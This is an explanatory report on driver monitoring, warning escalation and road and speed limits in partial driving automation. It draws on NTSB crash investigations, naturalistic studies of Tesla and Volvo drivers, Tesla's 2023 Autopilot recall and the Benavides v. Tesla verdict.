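At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in hands-free mode and well above the speed limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked. The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter; Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08.

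She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. At her speed, the stopped cars would have been visible for about five seconds, or possibly less because a car ahead of her had swerved out of the way.

Twenty-six seconds before impact, the system warned her for looking away, and 3 seconds later it registered her eyes on the road. For the last five seconds, it placed her gaze on the windshield in every reading and rated her as attentive with high confidence. The still image from two seconds before impact casts doubt on that rating. Her eyes are open and her face points forward, but her left hand holds a dark object at the top of the frame, with the thumb wrapped around it. Phone records show no call or text at that moment. Investigators could not examine the phone itself, so they don't know whether she was using an app.

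In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether a phone in that position could fool the system. They sat a man of similar height in a parked Mach-E, adjusted the steering column and his posture to match the crash image, and watched the system's readings live. He looked at markers on and just below the windshield, first without a phone and then while holding one at the top of the steering wheel.

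Whenever he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield." Without a phone, it classed a look at the top of the steering wheel as "Instruments." It also classed his looks at the markers correctly, except that the reading for one marker alternated between two zones when he held the phone sideways. The test involved one person in a stationary car and can't prove what the Philadelphia driver was looking at, but it shows that she could have read her phone without getting an alert.

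The gaze tracker measured the direction of gaze correctly, but the phone was in line with the road, so direction alone couldn't show which one the driver was looking at. The phone was also barely visible to the camera, because the camera sits on the steering column and the phone was above the wheel. In principle, a tracker could estimate distance from how far the eyes turn inward, since they turn inward more for close objects. The two eyes' lines of sight differ by about 7 degrees for a phone half a meter away and by almost nothing for a distant car. A tracker with errors of up to 4.1 degrees would struggle to use that difference reliably.

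A car could pass Euro NCAP's phone tests and still make the same mistake as the Ford. The tests include phones in the driver's lap, at several places on the steering wheel and in front of the windshield, but for the windshield position they exclude the central part of the driver's view, which is roughly where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held her phone.

Two weeks after publishing its report, the NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to NHTSA and Ford. It asked NHTSA to require that driver monitors in all new cars with partial automation warn about short glances away from the road that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the driver's view of it, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes, but only in new vehicles. Adding up glances and warning sooner should mostly require new software, while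 detecting a phone above the steering wheel may require a camera elsewhere in the car.

In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. In 2025, NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest, but that the agency had enough expertise to write the standards on its own.

### How long drivers look away

Recordings of everyday driving suggest that partial automation changes where people look. In a 2019 study by Gaspar and Carney, which the NTSB cites, ten people commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate. They spent 74 percent of their glance time on the road ahead and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their individual glances away from the road were longer, as was the maximum total time they looked away during a cluster of glances. A timer that restarts whenever the driver briefly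 looks up cannot measure that total.

In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Immediately after the drivers switched Autopilot on, they looked down and toward the center of the dashboard more often, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. This immediate change looks more like a choice than a decline in vigilance, which takes minutes.

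Drivers sometimes need to look away from the road ahead to check their mirrors. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses glances from 290 times when drivers switched Autopilot off in uneventful conditions. ScienceAlert reported that the drivers were more likely to look at the mirrors and side windows when driving manually. A rule that treats every zone except the windshield alike, as Ford's does, cannot distinguish a driver checking for traffic from one reading a screen. Euro NCAP allows carmakers to set different rules for the two kinds of glance.

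*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* used recordings of 19 drivers in Virginia and found that they kept their eyes off the road longer when automation was active than when it was available but switched off. Better automation may add to the problem. The NTSB cites 2025 work by Reagan and colleagues in which a carmaker's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, led to considerably more secondary activity than its earlier ones.

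Whether drivers have their hands on the wheel doesn't show where they are looking. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) found no relation between Tesla drivers' glances on and off the road and whether they kept their hands on the wheel.

The studies all found an effect in the same direction, but most of them are small and several involve only Teslas. Drivers also choose when to switch automation on, and they may do so when the road is easy and looking away feels safe. None of these results shows how many crashes the longer glances cause.

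### What gaze cannot show

Ford designed the Mach-E's driver monitor to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it works only when the driver is steering, so neither system is designed to detect drowsiness while BlueCruise is in control.

A camera could also detect drowsiness and sleep, because it can see the eyelids. Euro NCAP awards separate points for detecting drowsiness, for detecting eye closures of 1 to 2 seconds, and for detecting sleep, which it defines as eye closure for at least 3 seconds. It also awards points for detecting impairment from alcohol or drugs. For drowsiness and intoxication, however, carmakers describe their method in a dossier, and Euro NCAP only reserves the right to test it. After the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles detect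 alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving.

Mind-wandering is harder to detect from gaze than looking away from the road, and whether the driver understands what they see is harder still to detect. In the Volvo test-track experiment, a stricter gaze timer would not have helped in the final seconds before a crash, because the drivers who crashed were already looking at the object.

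## Warnings, slowdowns and lockouts

Once a monitor flags a driver as inattentive, the car has to get the driver's attention back, and do something safe if that fails. Most carmakers start with a gentle warning and escalate from there, because a gentle warning annoys drivers less and is less likely to startle them into swerving or braking hard. The later stages are for drivers who don't respond, whether they have fallen asleep or are ignoring the warnings.

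### From an icon to a stopped car

The first warning is an icon or message on a display. A driver who is looking elsewhere may miss it, so the car then adds a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibration, a tug on the seat belt or a short pulse of the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, some cars slow down while steering to stay in their lane. Some also call for help, and some finally lock the driver out of the automation.

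IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) sets time limits for these steps. In the test, the driver lets go of the wheel, looks down at its center and holds a foam block the size of a smartphone, while a second person watches the road. Timing starts when the driver disengages. To earn a "good" rating for its reminders, the car must use two kinds of signal, such as an icon and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds, it must either add a third kind or start to slow down. For an "acceptable" rating, the limits are 15 and 30 seconds.

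The IIHS rates the emergency measures separately. To rate "good," a car must begin slowing within 35 seconds, either to a stop or to no more than 10 mph. It must also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation until the driver restarts the car. The lockout may start only after the driver has taken control, because until then only the automation is steering. A car with only one of these three measures rates "marginal."

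At 70 mph, a car travels about 1,000 feet in 10 seconds and more than two-thirds of a mile in 35. Escalation at this pace can help when a driver has fallen asleep, but it does little about short glances like those before the San Antonio crash.

Stopping the car is also dangerous. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes involved stationary vehicles on a highway, and a car that stops in its lane because its driver isn't responding creates the same hazard. A call for help may shorten how long it stays there, but the danger is a good reason to make stopping the last step.

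Systems differ in how quickly they reach each stage. Ford's hands-free mode usually sounds its chime after the driver looks away for 5 seconds. Tesla's Autopilot took longer to make a sound, at least in the 2020 Model 3 cars that *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied. Those cars monitored drivers through steering torque alone. The table shows how long each stage lasted when drivers did not respond to the first warning in time.

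| Stage | Signal | Average (s) | Longest (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Small gray icon, text and flashing blue light, no sound | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing, one short tone | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| 3 and 4 | Two short tones, then a large red icon, continuous tone, slowdown and lockout | 8.9 | 19.8 |

A driver who ignored the silent icon for the full 15 seconds would hear the first tone too late even for the IIHS's "acceptable" rating, because the IIHS starts timing before the icon appears. But Autopilot did not always follow the same steps, and three times it went straight from the icon to the continuous tone. Like other carmakers, Tesla varies the timing with the road and the driver's behavior, and does not disclose the exact rules.

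### A month with Autopilot

The 14 drivers in the Tesla study had never used partial automation. Each received 90 minutes of training and then used a Model 3 as their own car for a month, while cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, 98 percent of which ended at the first stage. That is an average of one first-stage warning every 3.2 miles, the figure the NTSB cites.

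Drivers mostly ended the warnings by nudging the steering wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another part of the body to do it. Turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel also worked, because Autopilot treated this as a sign of engagement.

Over the month, the rate of first-stage warnings rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Warnings that escalated fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth.

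The reminders may have made drivers more attentive. Warnings escalate only after a driver has failed to respond for a long time, so the decline in escalated warnings suggests that very long lapses became rarer. Shorter lapses are probably safer, because the risk of a crash rises the longer a driver looks away.

Drivers may instead have learned the least they had to do to silence the warning. Their behavior around first-stage warnings fits this explanation better. By the fourth week, the share of time with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities such as eating or using a phone by 9 points. Drivers took about as long as before to put a hand back on the wheel, but let go again about a second sooner after the warning ended.

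In the first week, 80 percent of warnings began while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently without applying enough torque. By the fourth week, that share fell to 43 percent. Combined with the overall warning rates, these figures suggest that warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel more than tripled, from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. The estimate is rough because the video did not always show the driver's hands.

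The evidence on where drivers looked is weaker. They spent 9 percentage points more of the time looking down or over their shoulders, but 8 points less looking at the center display, so their total time looking at the road probably changed little. The study analyzed behavior only in the seconds around warnings. It can't show whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips, or how much of the change came from getting used to an unfamiliar car.

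In a 2024 IIHS press release, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Mueller called the reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" but wanted better safeguards so that the change would be to pay more attention. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that doing so counts as paying attention.

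### The same pattern in a Volvo

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) measured distraction more directly. They lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each and analyzed 8,619.5 miles of highway driving. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and uses a torque sensor to check that they do.

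Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which seemed to keep the automatic steering active for longer stretches. Group C drove after the second, which added escalating warnings. The icon changed from amber to red, and the tones changed from repeating to pulsing.

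The table gives the percentage of driving time that each group spent on activities such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| C | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

Drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at the start of the month, but more distracted with it by the end. Group C had the strongest warnings, yet its drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start.

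This doesn't show that stronger warnings backfire. The researchers recruited group C for its highway mileage and emphasized the benefits of the automation in its training, and its cars also had the improved steering. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. The increases in groups A and B are also based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of 1 hour and group B for 0.6 hours.

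Still, group B shows how a driver can follow the rule without paying attention. With Pilot Assist on, its drivers almost always had at least one hand on the wheel, so a hands-on warning would have had nothing to correct. Yet by the end of the month they were doing something other than driving for a quarter of the time.

### Recall 23V-838

In December 2023, following NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot crashes, Tesla made the largest attempt so far to strengthen an escalation after release. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which covers 2,031,220 cars, Tesla acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. It also wrote that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It delivered the remedy as a software update.

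NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes five changes:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, steering hard enough to cancel Autosteer also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realize that the steering assistance has gone.
- Away from highways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and other traffic controls.
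- The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

The suspension works through a system of strikes. A driver can get a strike for letting a warning escalate or for receiving frequent warnings, and other conditions may also apply. Three strikes make a "strikeout," in which the car forces Autopilot off. Three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, lead to the one-week suspension. By this description, a suspension takes at least 9 strikes, and in some cars 15.

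On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites crashes in updated cars, the agency's own early tests, and the single-pull setting, a part of the remedy that owners had to opt in to and could easily reverse. Drivers could change this setting even while driving.

NHTSA had identified 20 crashes in cars with the remedy, all of the types that had led to the recall. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently overridden the automated steering by accident.

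The remedy did not prevent all such crashes, and the count of 20 does not establish whether it made them less frequent. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in about a year before the recall, or 18 a month, while 20 in four and a half months is only about 4 a month. However, the new count was preliminary and covered only updated cars, many of which had not had the software for the whole period. Without the number of miles driven, neither NHTSA nor Tesla can conclude much from the comparison.

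With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after Tesla's recall update. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra checks that follow activation, though NHTSA did not say in which direction. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the agency.

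Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response to NHTSA's information request, so there is no public version (NHTSA, *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). The company has repeatedly said in public that Autopilot doesn't make a car self-driving and is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). In August 2024, NHTSA gave Tesla another week to supply attachments about software updates it had made outside the recall (NHTSA, 2024). It is unclear whether the agency has since closed the query. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of the recalled cars had received the remedy by the end of 2025.

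NHTSA's questions about the recall did not cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver to watch the road. The public record of the recall doesn't show how far Tesla has tightened or loosened its monitoring of drivers who use that system. Regulators have raised concerns about a different warning in Full Self-Driving, which should alert drivers when the car's road cameras are impaired. In crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In each case it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA moved that investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026, and Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* put its scope at about 3.2 million vehicles.

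### Early warnings and false alarms

Carmakers could warn drivers earlier by shortening the timer, but a shorter timer also produces more false alarms. Suppose an attentive driver grips the wheel so lightly that the sensor sometimes detects no torque, and that these gaps last 10 seconds on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. The proportion of gaps that outlast a timer of T seconds is then e^(−T/10), so a 30-second timer would give a false alarm in 5 percent of them and a 15-second timer in 22 percent. With the shorter timer, a driver who really had let go would get the warning 15 seconds sooner, but there would be more than four times as many false alarms.

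False alarms were common in the Tesla study. Where the video showed the driver's hands, 52 percent of first-stage warnings began with at least one hand on the wheel. These were false alarms under Tesla's hands-on rule, although some of the drivers may have been looking at a phone. Drivers who get the same warning whether they hold the wheel lightly or let go have less reason to hold it, which might help explain why so many stopped holding it.

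Escalation limits the harm from a false alarm by starting with something mild, since a silent icon matters much less than a sudden slowdown. But even an icon prompting drivers to nudge the wheel can draw their eyes off the road. Drivers looked toward the road 77 percent of the time before a first-stage warning and only 56 percent during it, mainly because they looked at the display instead.

Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the warnings sooner, escalating them faster and adjusting both to the driver's record, such as the number of recent warnings and how far they escalated. A careful driver would see few changes, while someone who had ignored three warnings in ten minutes would get less time before the next. They had not tested this approach. It would depend on a sensor that can distinguish these two kinds of driver, which is a reason to add a camera rather than shorten a torque timer.

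### Mild penalties and severe ones

A lockout is a penalty as well as a safety measure. Research on crime generally suggests that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This favors small penalties that reliably follow the behavior, though drivers using automation may not respond as offenders do. In a simple economic model, by contrast, people weigh the size of a penalty multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of losing Autopilot for 100 minutes would deter as much as the certain loss of one minute.

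The Tesla study offers some evidence that lockouts deter misuse. The number of lockouts fell each week, and Mueller and colleagues consider them effective deterrents. However, 12 of the 16 lockouts involved a single driver, and the study had no comparison group without the feature. That driver's behavior changed only after many lockouts, which suggests that losing the system for one trip was a weak deterrent for the person who most needed one.

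Drivers also have to understand a penalty for it to deter them. After 5 of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on within about five minutes, twice after only 2 seconds. These drivers may have missed the message on the screen or not understood it. Even then, a lockout prevents further misuse during the trip.

The larger problem is choosing which behavior to penalize. In the Tesla study, the system locked drivers out for ignoring warnings, and they largely stopped ignoring them. Letting go of the wheel brought only a silent icon and a nudge, and drivers did it more often. Looking away carried an even smaller penalty because the torque sensor could not detect it.

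Tesla's strike system partly addresses this, because frequent warnings can now lead to a strike even if the driver responds to each one. But if half of first-stage warnings are mistaken, as in the Tesla study, a driver who keeps a light hand on the wheel could get a false alarm about every six miles. Counting every warning would penalize careful drivers along with careless ones, and requiring many strikes before a suspension delays the penalty for both. A carmaker can penalize misuse promptly and fairly only if its monitor is rarely wrong.

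## Limits on where and how fast the system runs

Limits on road and speed depend on the car and its surroundings, not on a judgment about the driver. A car can usually detect whether it is on a highway more reliably than whether its driver is paying attention, and the driver can't change the result by nudging the wheel. But these limits fail if nothing enforces them or if they allow conditions that the system can't handle.

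### Written limits and enforced limits

A carmaker can state the limits of a system's operational design domain only in the owner's manual, or it can have the software enforce them. Tesla relied on the manual for the Model S that crashed near Williston in 2016. According to the NTSB, the manual repeatedly told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which have entrance and exit ramps and no crossing traffic. The driver was on a four-lane road with intersections and private driveways. Autopilot worked there because the software had "no hard constraint" on the type of road.

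The manual's advice had a good technical basis. The truck was turning across the car's path, and when NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers after the crash, none reported having designed automatic brakes for that situation in cars up to the 2016 model year. This weakness hardly matters on a road without crossing traffic, but the road near Williston had crossing traffic, so the driver was the only protection against such a collision.

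In July 2023, a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in one of the fatal crashes that NHTSA reviewed. If Tesla's software had restricted Autopilot to limited-access highways, neither driver could have used it on these roads. They might still have failed to notice the trucks, but they would have been steering the cars themselves.

### How a car enforces its limits

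A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that software uses to confine a system to certain places. Ford's BlueCruise has one for its hands-free mode, and the NTSB describes the checks involved.

The car first has to work out which road it is on. Satellite positioning can be off by several meters, enough to confuse a highway with the frontage road beside it. Software typically compares the car's position, heading and recent path with the roads on a stored map, a step called map matching. The car can then check whether that stretch of road is approved. Ford's approved stretches, called Blue Zones, are limited-access highways with detailed maps, lanes within a set range of widths, and no curves tighter than a set radius.

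A map shows the road as it was when it was surveyed, so the car must also check current conditions. The Ford's forward camera must detect lane markings on both sides, and the car must be centered between them. The system also checks the car's speed, whether the driver is looking ahead, and whether the driver is applying torque to the wheel. It won't start if any of these checks fails. Most of the checks continue while the system is running, but the torque check doesn't in hands-free mode.

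Preventing automation from starting is fairly safe because the driver is already in control. Ending it in a moving car is harder to do safely. Ford partly avoids this problem by switching to a hands-required mode above 80 mph, in which the system keeps steering.

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | Blue Zones only | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| Driver monitoring | Gaze | Gaze and steering torque |
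| Maximum cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| Must automatic emergency braking be on? | No | No |
| Must speed-limit assistance be on? | No | No |

The NTSB praised the geofence because it does not rely on drivers to follow instructions. The agency was less satisfied with the hands-required mode, which drivers can use on roads that may be unsuitable, and called the 113 mph maximum "clearly excessive." Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is about twice as long at 113 mph as at 80 mph. Even the new federal standard for automatic emergency braking, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires the brakes to activate only at speeds up to about 90 mph.

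The 80 mph limit on hands-free mode is also higher than the system's abilities justify, because above 65 mph the Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Both fatal BlueCruise crashes happened between 65 and 80 mph. The geofence worked as designed but could not prevent them, because they happened on roads that Ford had approved.

### A 45 mph work zone at 72 mph

The Philadelphia crash happened in a long-term work zone. The state had lowered the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph and narrowed the lanes from 12 feet to 11. A work zone alone does not restrict BlueCruise, although closed or much narrower lanes usually do. The 11-foot lanes were wide enough, so hands-free mode kept running at about 72 mph.

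Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could have slowed the car. It finds the speed limit from the map and road signs, and adjusts the cruising speed to match. But drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, and can use BlueCruise without it. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off in Philadelphia because the car was going faster than 65 mph, the most that its highest setting would have allowed there.

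That setting would have made little difference. An attentive driver could have seen the stopped cars from at least 524 feet away if nothing was in the way. A car covers that distance in 5.0 seconds at 72 mph, 5.5 seconds at 65 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. Speed assistance with a 20 mph tolerance would therefore have given the driver only half a second more to react, compared with almost three seconds more if it had held the car to the 45 mph limit.

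The car's safety systems also work better at lower speeds. At 45 mph, the adaptive cruise control can slow for a stationary vehicle if it recognizes one. The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking had done well in tests with a stopped car ahead. Euro NCAP ran the fastest of these tests, at about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that the automatic braking and collision warning would have been more likely to help if the driver had kept to the speed limit.

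### The case for mandatory braking and speed assistance

Drivers of the Mach-E can switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, though emergency braking turns back on the next time the car starts. The NTSB objects that drivers can remove this backup when they are likely to be less attentive.

The NTSB makes a similar argument about speed. Ford's 20 mph tolerance leaves drivers responsible for how fast they go, but to choose sensibly they would have to know how poorly the sensors detect stationary cars at night and at highway speed. The NTSB does not think expecting this of drivers is an effective safety strategy, and its view is supported by the fact that the manual doesn't mention the 65 mph cutoff.

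The two crashes are better evidence for limiting speed than for requiring drivers to keep automatic emergency braking on. It was on in both cars but never activated. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. The requirement would have changed nothing in either crash, though it will matter more as automatic braking improves.

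Speed limits would still be needed even with better brakes. The new federal standard requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph, like the one in San Antonio, would still hit the vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance as a car that could just stop from 62 mph. Going 12 mph faster adds much more than 12 mph to the impact speed because the energy the brakes must absorb depends on the square of speed. Ignoring the short delay before the brakes reach full force, the impact speed is √(74² − 62²), or about 40 mph. Braking would still greatly reduce the danger, since a study that the NTSB cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash at about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

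The NTSB recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking during BlueCruise in new vehicles and set a speed tolerance suited to the system's abilities, the traffic and the road. It did not specify a number or explicitly tell Ford to require speed assistance, and a tighter tolerance has no effect if the driver leaves that feature off. The NTSB addressed this problem in a broader recommendation to the US Department of Transportation, which asked for guidelines under which braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring would all run alongside partial automation. It also asked for maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

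The NTSB also criticized BlueCruise for not requiring more attention in the work zone. At 72 mph, the car travels 528 feet in the 5 seconds before Ford's first gaze alert, slightly more than the distance at which the stopped cars became visible. A driver who looked away just as the cars came into view could have hit them before hearing a chime. But a shorter timer probably would not have alerted the Philadelphia driver, because the camera had registered her as looking at the windshield.

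Some carmakers vary their monitoring with the road. After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time before its hands-off warning and made the timing depend partly on whether the car was on a preferred type of road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. Tesla's 2023 recall added stricter checks near traffic lights. With these changes, the car monitors drivers more strictly on harder roads, but drivers can still use the automation there.

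### Matching freedom to supervision

During its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA compared Tesla's system with those of other carmakers. It requested engineering information from the companies and tested cars itself. The comparison covered where each system could run, how it detected and responded to hazards, how much control it took, how easily drivers could switch it on, how it checked their engagement, and what the maker called it.

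NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak driver engagement system with permissive operation. In the agency's view, this combination left a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. The agency added in its closing summary that Autopilot's degree of control and ease of use gave drivers more confidence.

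NHTSA's comparison was a judgment about design, and the agency did not publish scores for the other systems. NHTSA also did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts, because Tesla received data directly from its cars, while most of the other companies learned of crashes mainly from customers. The finding therefore doesn't show how many more crashes per mile Autopilot had.

Still, it supports the sensible rule that the more situations a system can run in, the better its driver monitoring has to be. A carmaker with weak monitoring can improve it or restrict the system to easier conditions.

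The work zone in Philadelphia shows roughly how driver monitoring and operating limits interact. If a hazard becomes visible at distance D and the car travels at speed v, an attentive driver has D/v seconds to respond. If the monitor lets the driver look away for T seconds, the driver has only D/v − T seconds in the worst case. At the work zone, Ford's 5-second timer would leave no time at 72 mph and 2.9 seconds at 45 mph. A 3-second timer would leave 4.9 seconds at 45 mph. A carmaker can give drivers more time by shortening the timer, lowering the speed or limiting the system to roads with longer views ahead. The calculation assumes that the driver looks back as soon as the timer runs out and notices the hazard at once, so real margins would be smaller.

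Some conditions are unsuitable for the system even when the driver is monitored. In the loss-of-grip crashes that NHTSA identified, drivers were using the system on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. The cars generally left their lanes almost immediately after the automatic steering lost control, so even an attentive driver had little time to react. None of these crashes was fatal, but they are a good reason to keep the system off on slippery roads. This is harder to enforce than a limit on road type, because a map can't show that a road is wet.

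### Recommendation H-17-41

After the Williston crash, the NTSB sent another recommendation, H-17-41, to the six carmakers it had asked for better driver monitoring. It asked them to add safeguards that would limit partial automation to the conditions it was designed for. Robert Sumwalt, then the agency's chairman, said carmakers should be able to do this with GPS maps and that the problem was industrywide, KQED reported.

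Four years later, Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had still not responded, according to TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. It is less clear how the other five companies answered this recommendation. Ford was not among the six, but its geofence restricts hands-free driving in the way the NTSB had asked them to restrict their systems.

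The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method." The NTSB answered in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) that Level 2 cars could already determine their location and road type and judge whether the road suited the system. By then the main obstacle was apparently not technical. In 2026, the NTSB still found that carmakers differed substantially, with some restricting where their systems ran and others relying on drivers to follow the rules.

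### Objections to hard limits

Maps go out of date, and they can then allow automation where it is unsafe or block it where it would be safe. In Philadelphia, the Ford's map had a speed limit of 55 mph where the posted limit was 45. When the map and the camera disagree, Ford's system uses the camera's reading. This should have produced the right limit in the work zone if speed assistance had been on, but a camera can also misread or miss a sign. Using the lower of the two limits would be more cautious, but it would occasionally make a car drive too slowly for the traffic around it.

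Another objection is that withdrawing automation at a boundary could itself cause crashes. The closest evidence comes from crashes in which Tesla drivers had apparently canceled the automatic steering by accident, usually less than five seconds before the crash. An announced handover should be safer than one the driver doesn't notice, and a car with a map can warn the driver well before a fixed boundary. At 70 mph, giving one minute's notice means starting the warning a little over a mile ahead. Sudden changes, such as lane markings disappearing, leave less time.

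Ford's switch to hands-required mode is gentler than turning off the automated steering. The San Antonio driver took the wheel promptly after two of these switches earlier in his trip, but two cases are weak evidence that the switch is safe.

The broadest objection is that the driver is responsible. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, argues that carmakers do not have to prevent every reckless use of their products, and that making them liable for misuse would discourage safety technology. But the IIHS sees no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, so drivers may lose little besides convenience when the system refuses to run on an unsuitable road. A carmaker that makes misuse easy can also share the blame with the driver, as a Florida jury decided in 2025.

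### Benavides v. Tesla

The case concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot was searching for his phone while pressing the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and hit an SUV parked off the road, killing Naibel Benavides Leon.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car was defective because it lacked a geofence to keep Autopilot from running there, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. On August 1, 2025, the jury found Tesla liable, in what Law360 described as the first verdict to find Autopilot defective. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School (2025).

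The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, assigned Tesla about $42.6 million of that, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, although some reports gave the full $329 million in damages. A federal judge later rejected Tesla's attempt to overturn the verdict, as S&P Global's *US federal judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla* reported.

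In its brief to the appeals court, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that under Florida law, a car must be judged by the technology of its time, and argues that the three features were not standard in 2019. It also objects that the jury penalized Tesla for offering driver assistance, since nobody would have expected a geofence in a car without it. But drivers are not tempted to stop supervising a car that lacks automatic steering, so it is reasonable to hold a car that has it to a higher standard. The NTSB had also asked Tesla for limits of this kind two years before the crash.

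Tesla's stronger argument is that the driver had his foot on the accelerator. He was overriding part of the automation, and he might have searched for his phone in the same way if a geofence had kept Autopilot off. The verdict also shows little about how much the missing geofence mattered to the jury, because the plaintiffs' case included two other features and a claim about warnings.

Tesla's appeal is pending before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). On July 9, 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber argues that this cap should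 be based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

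## Shared steering, product names and what drivers believe

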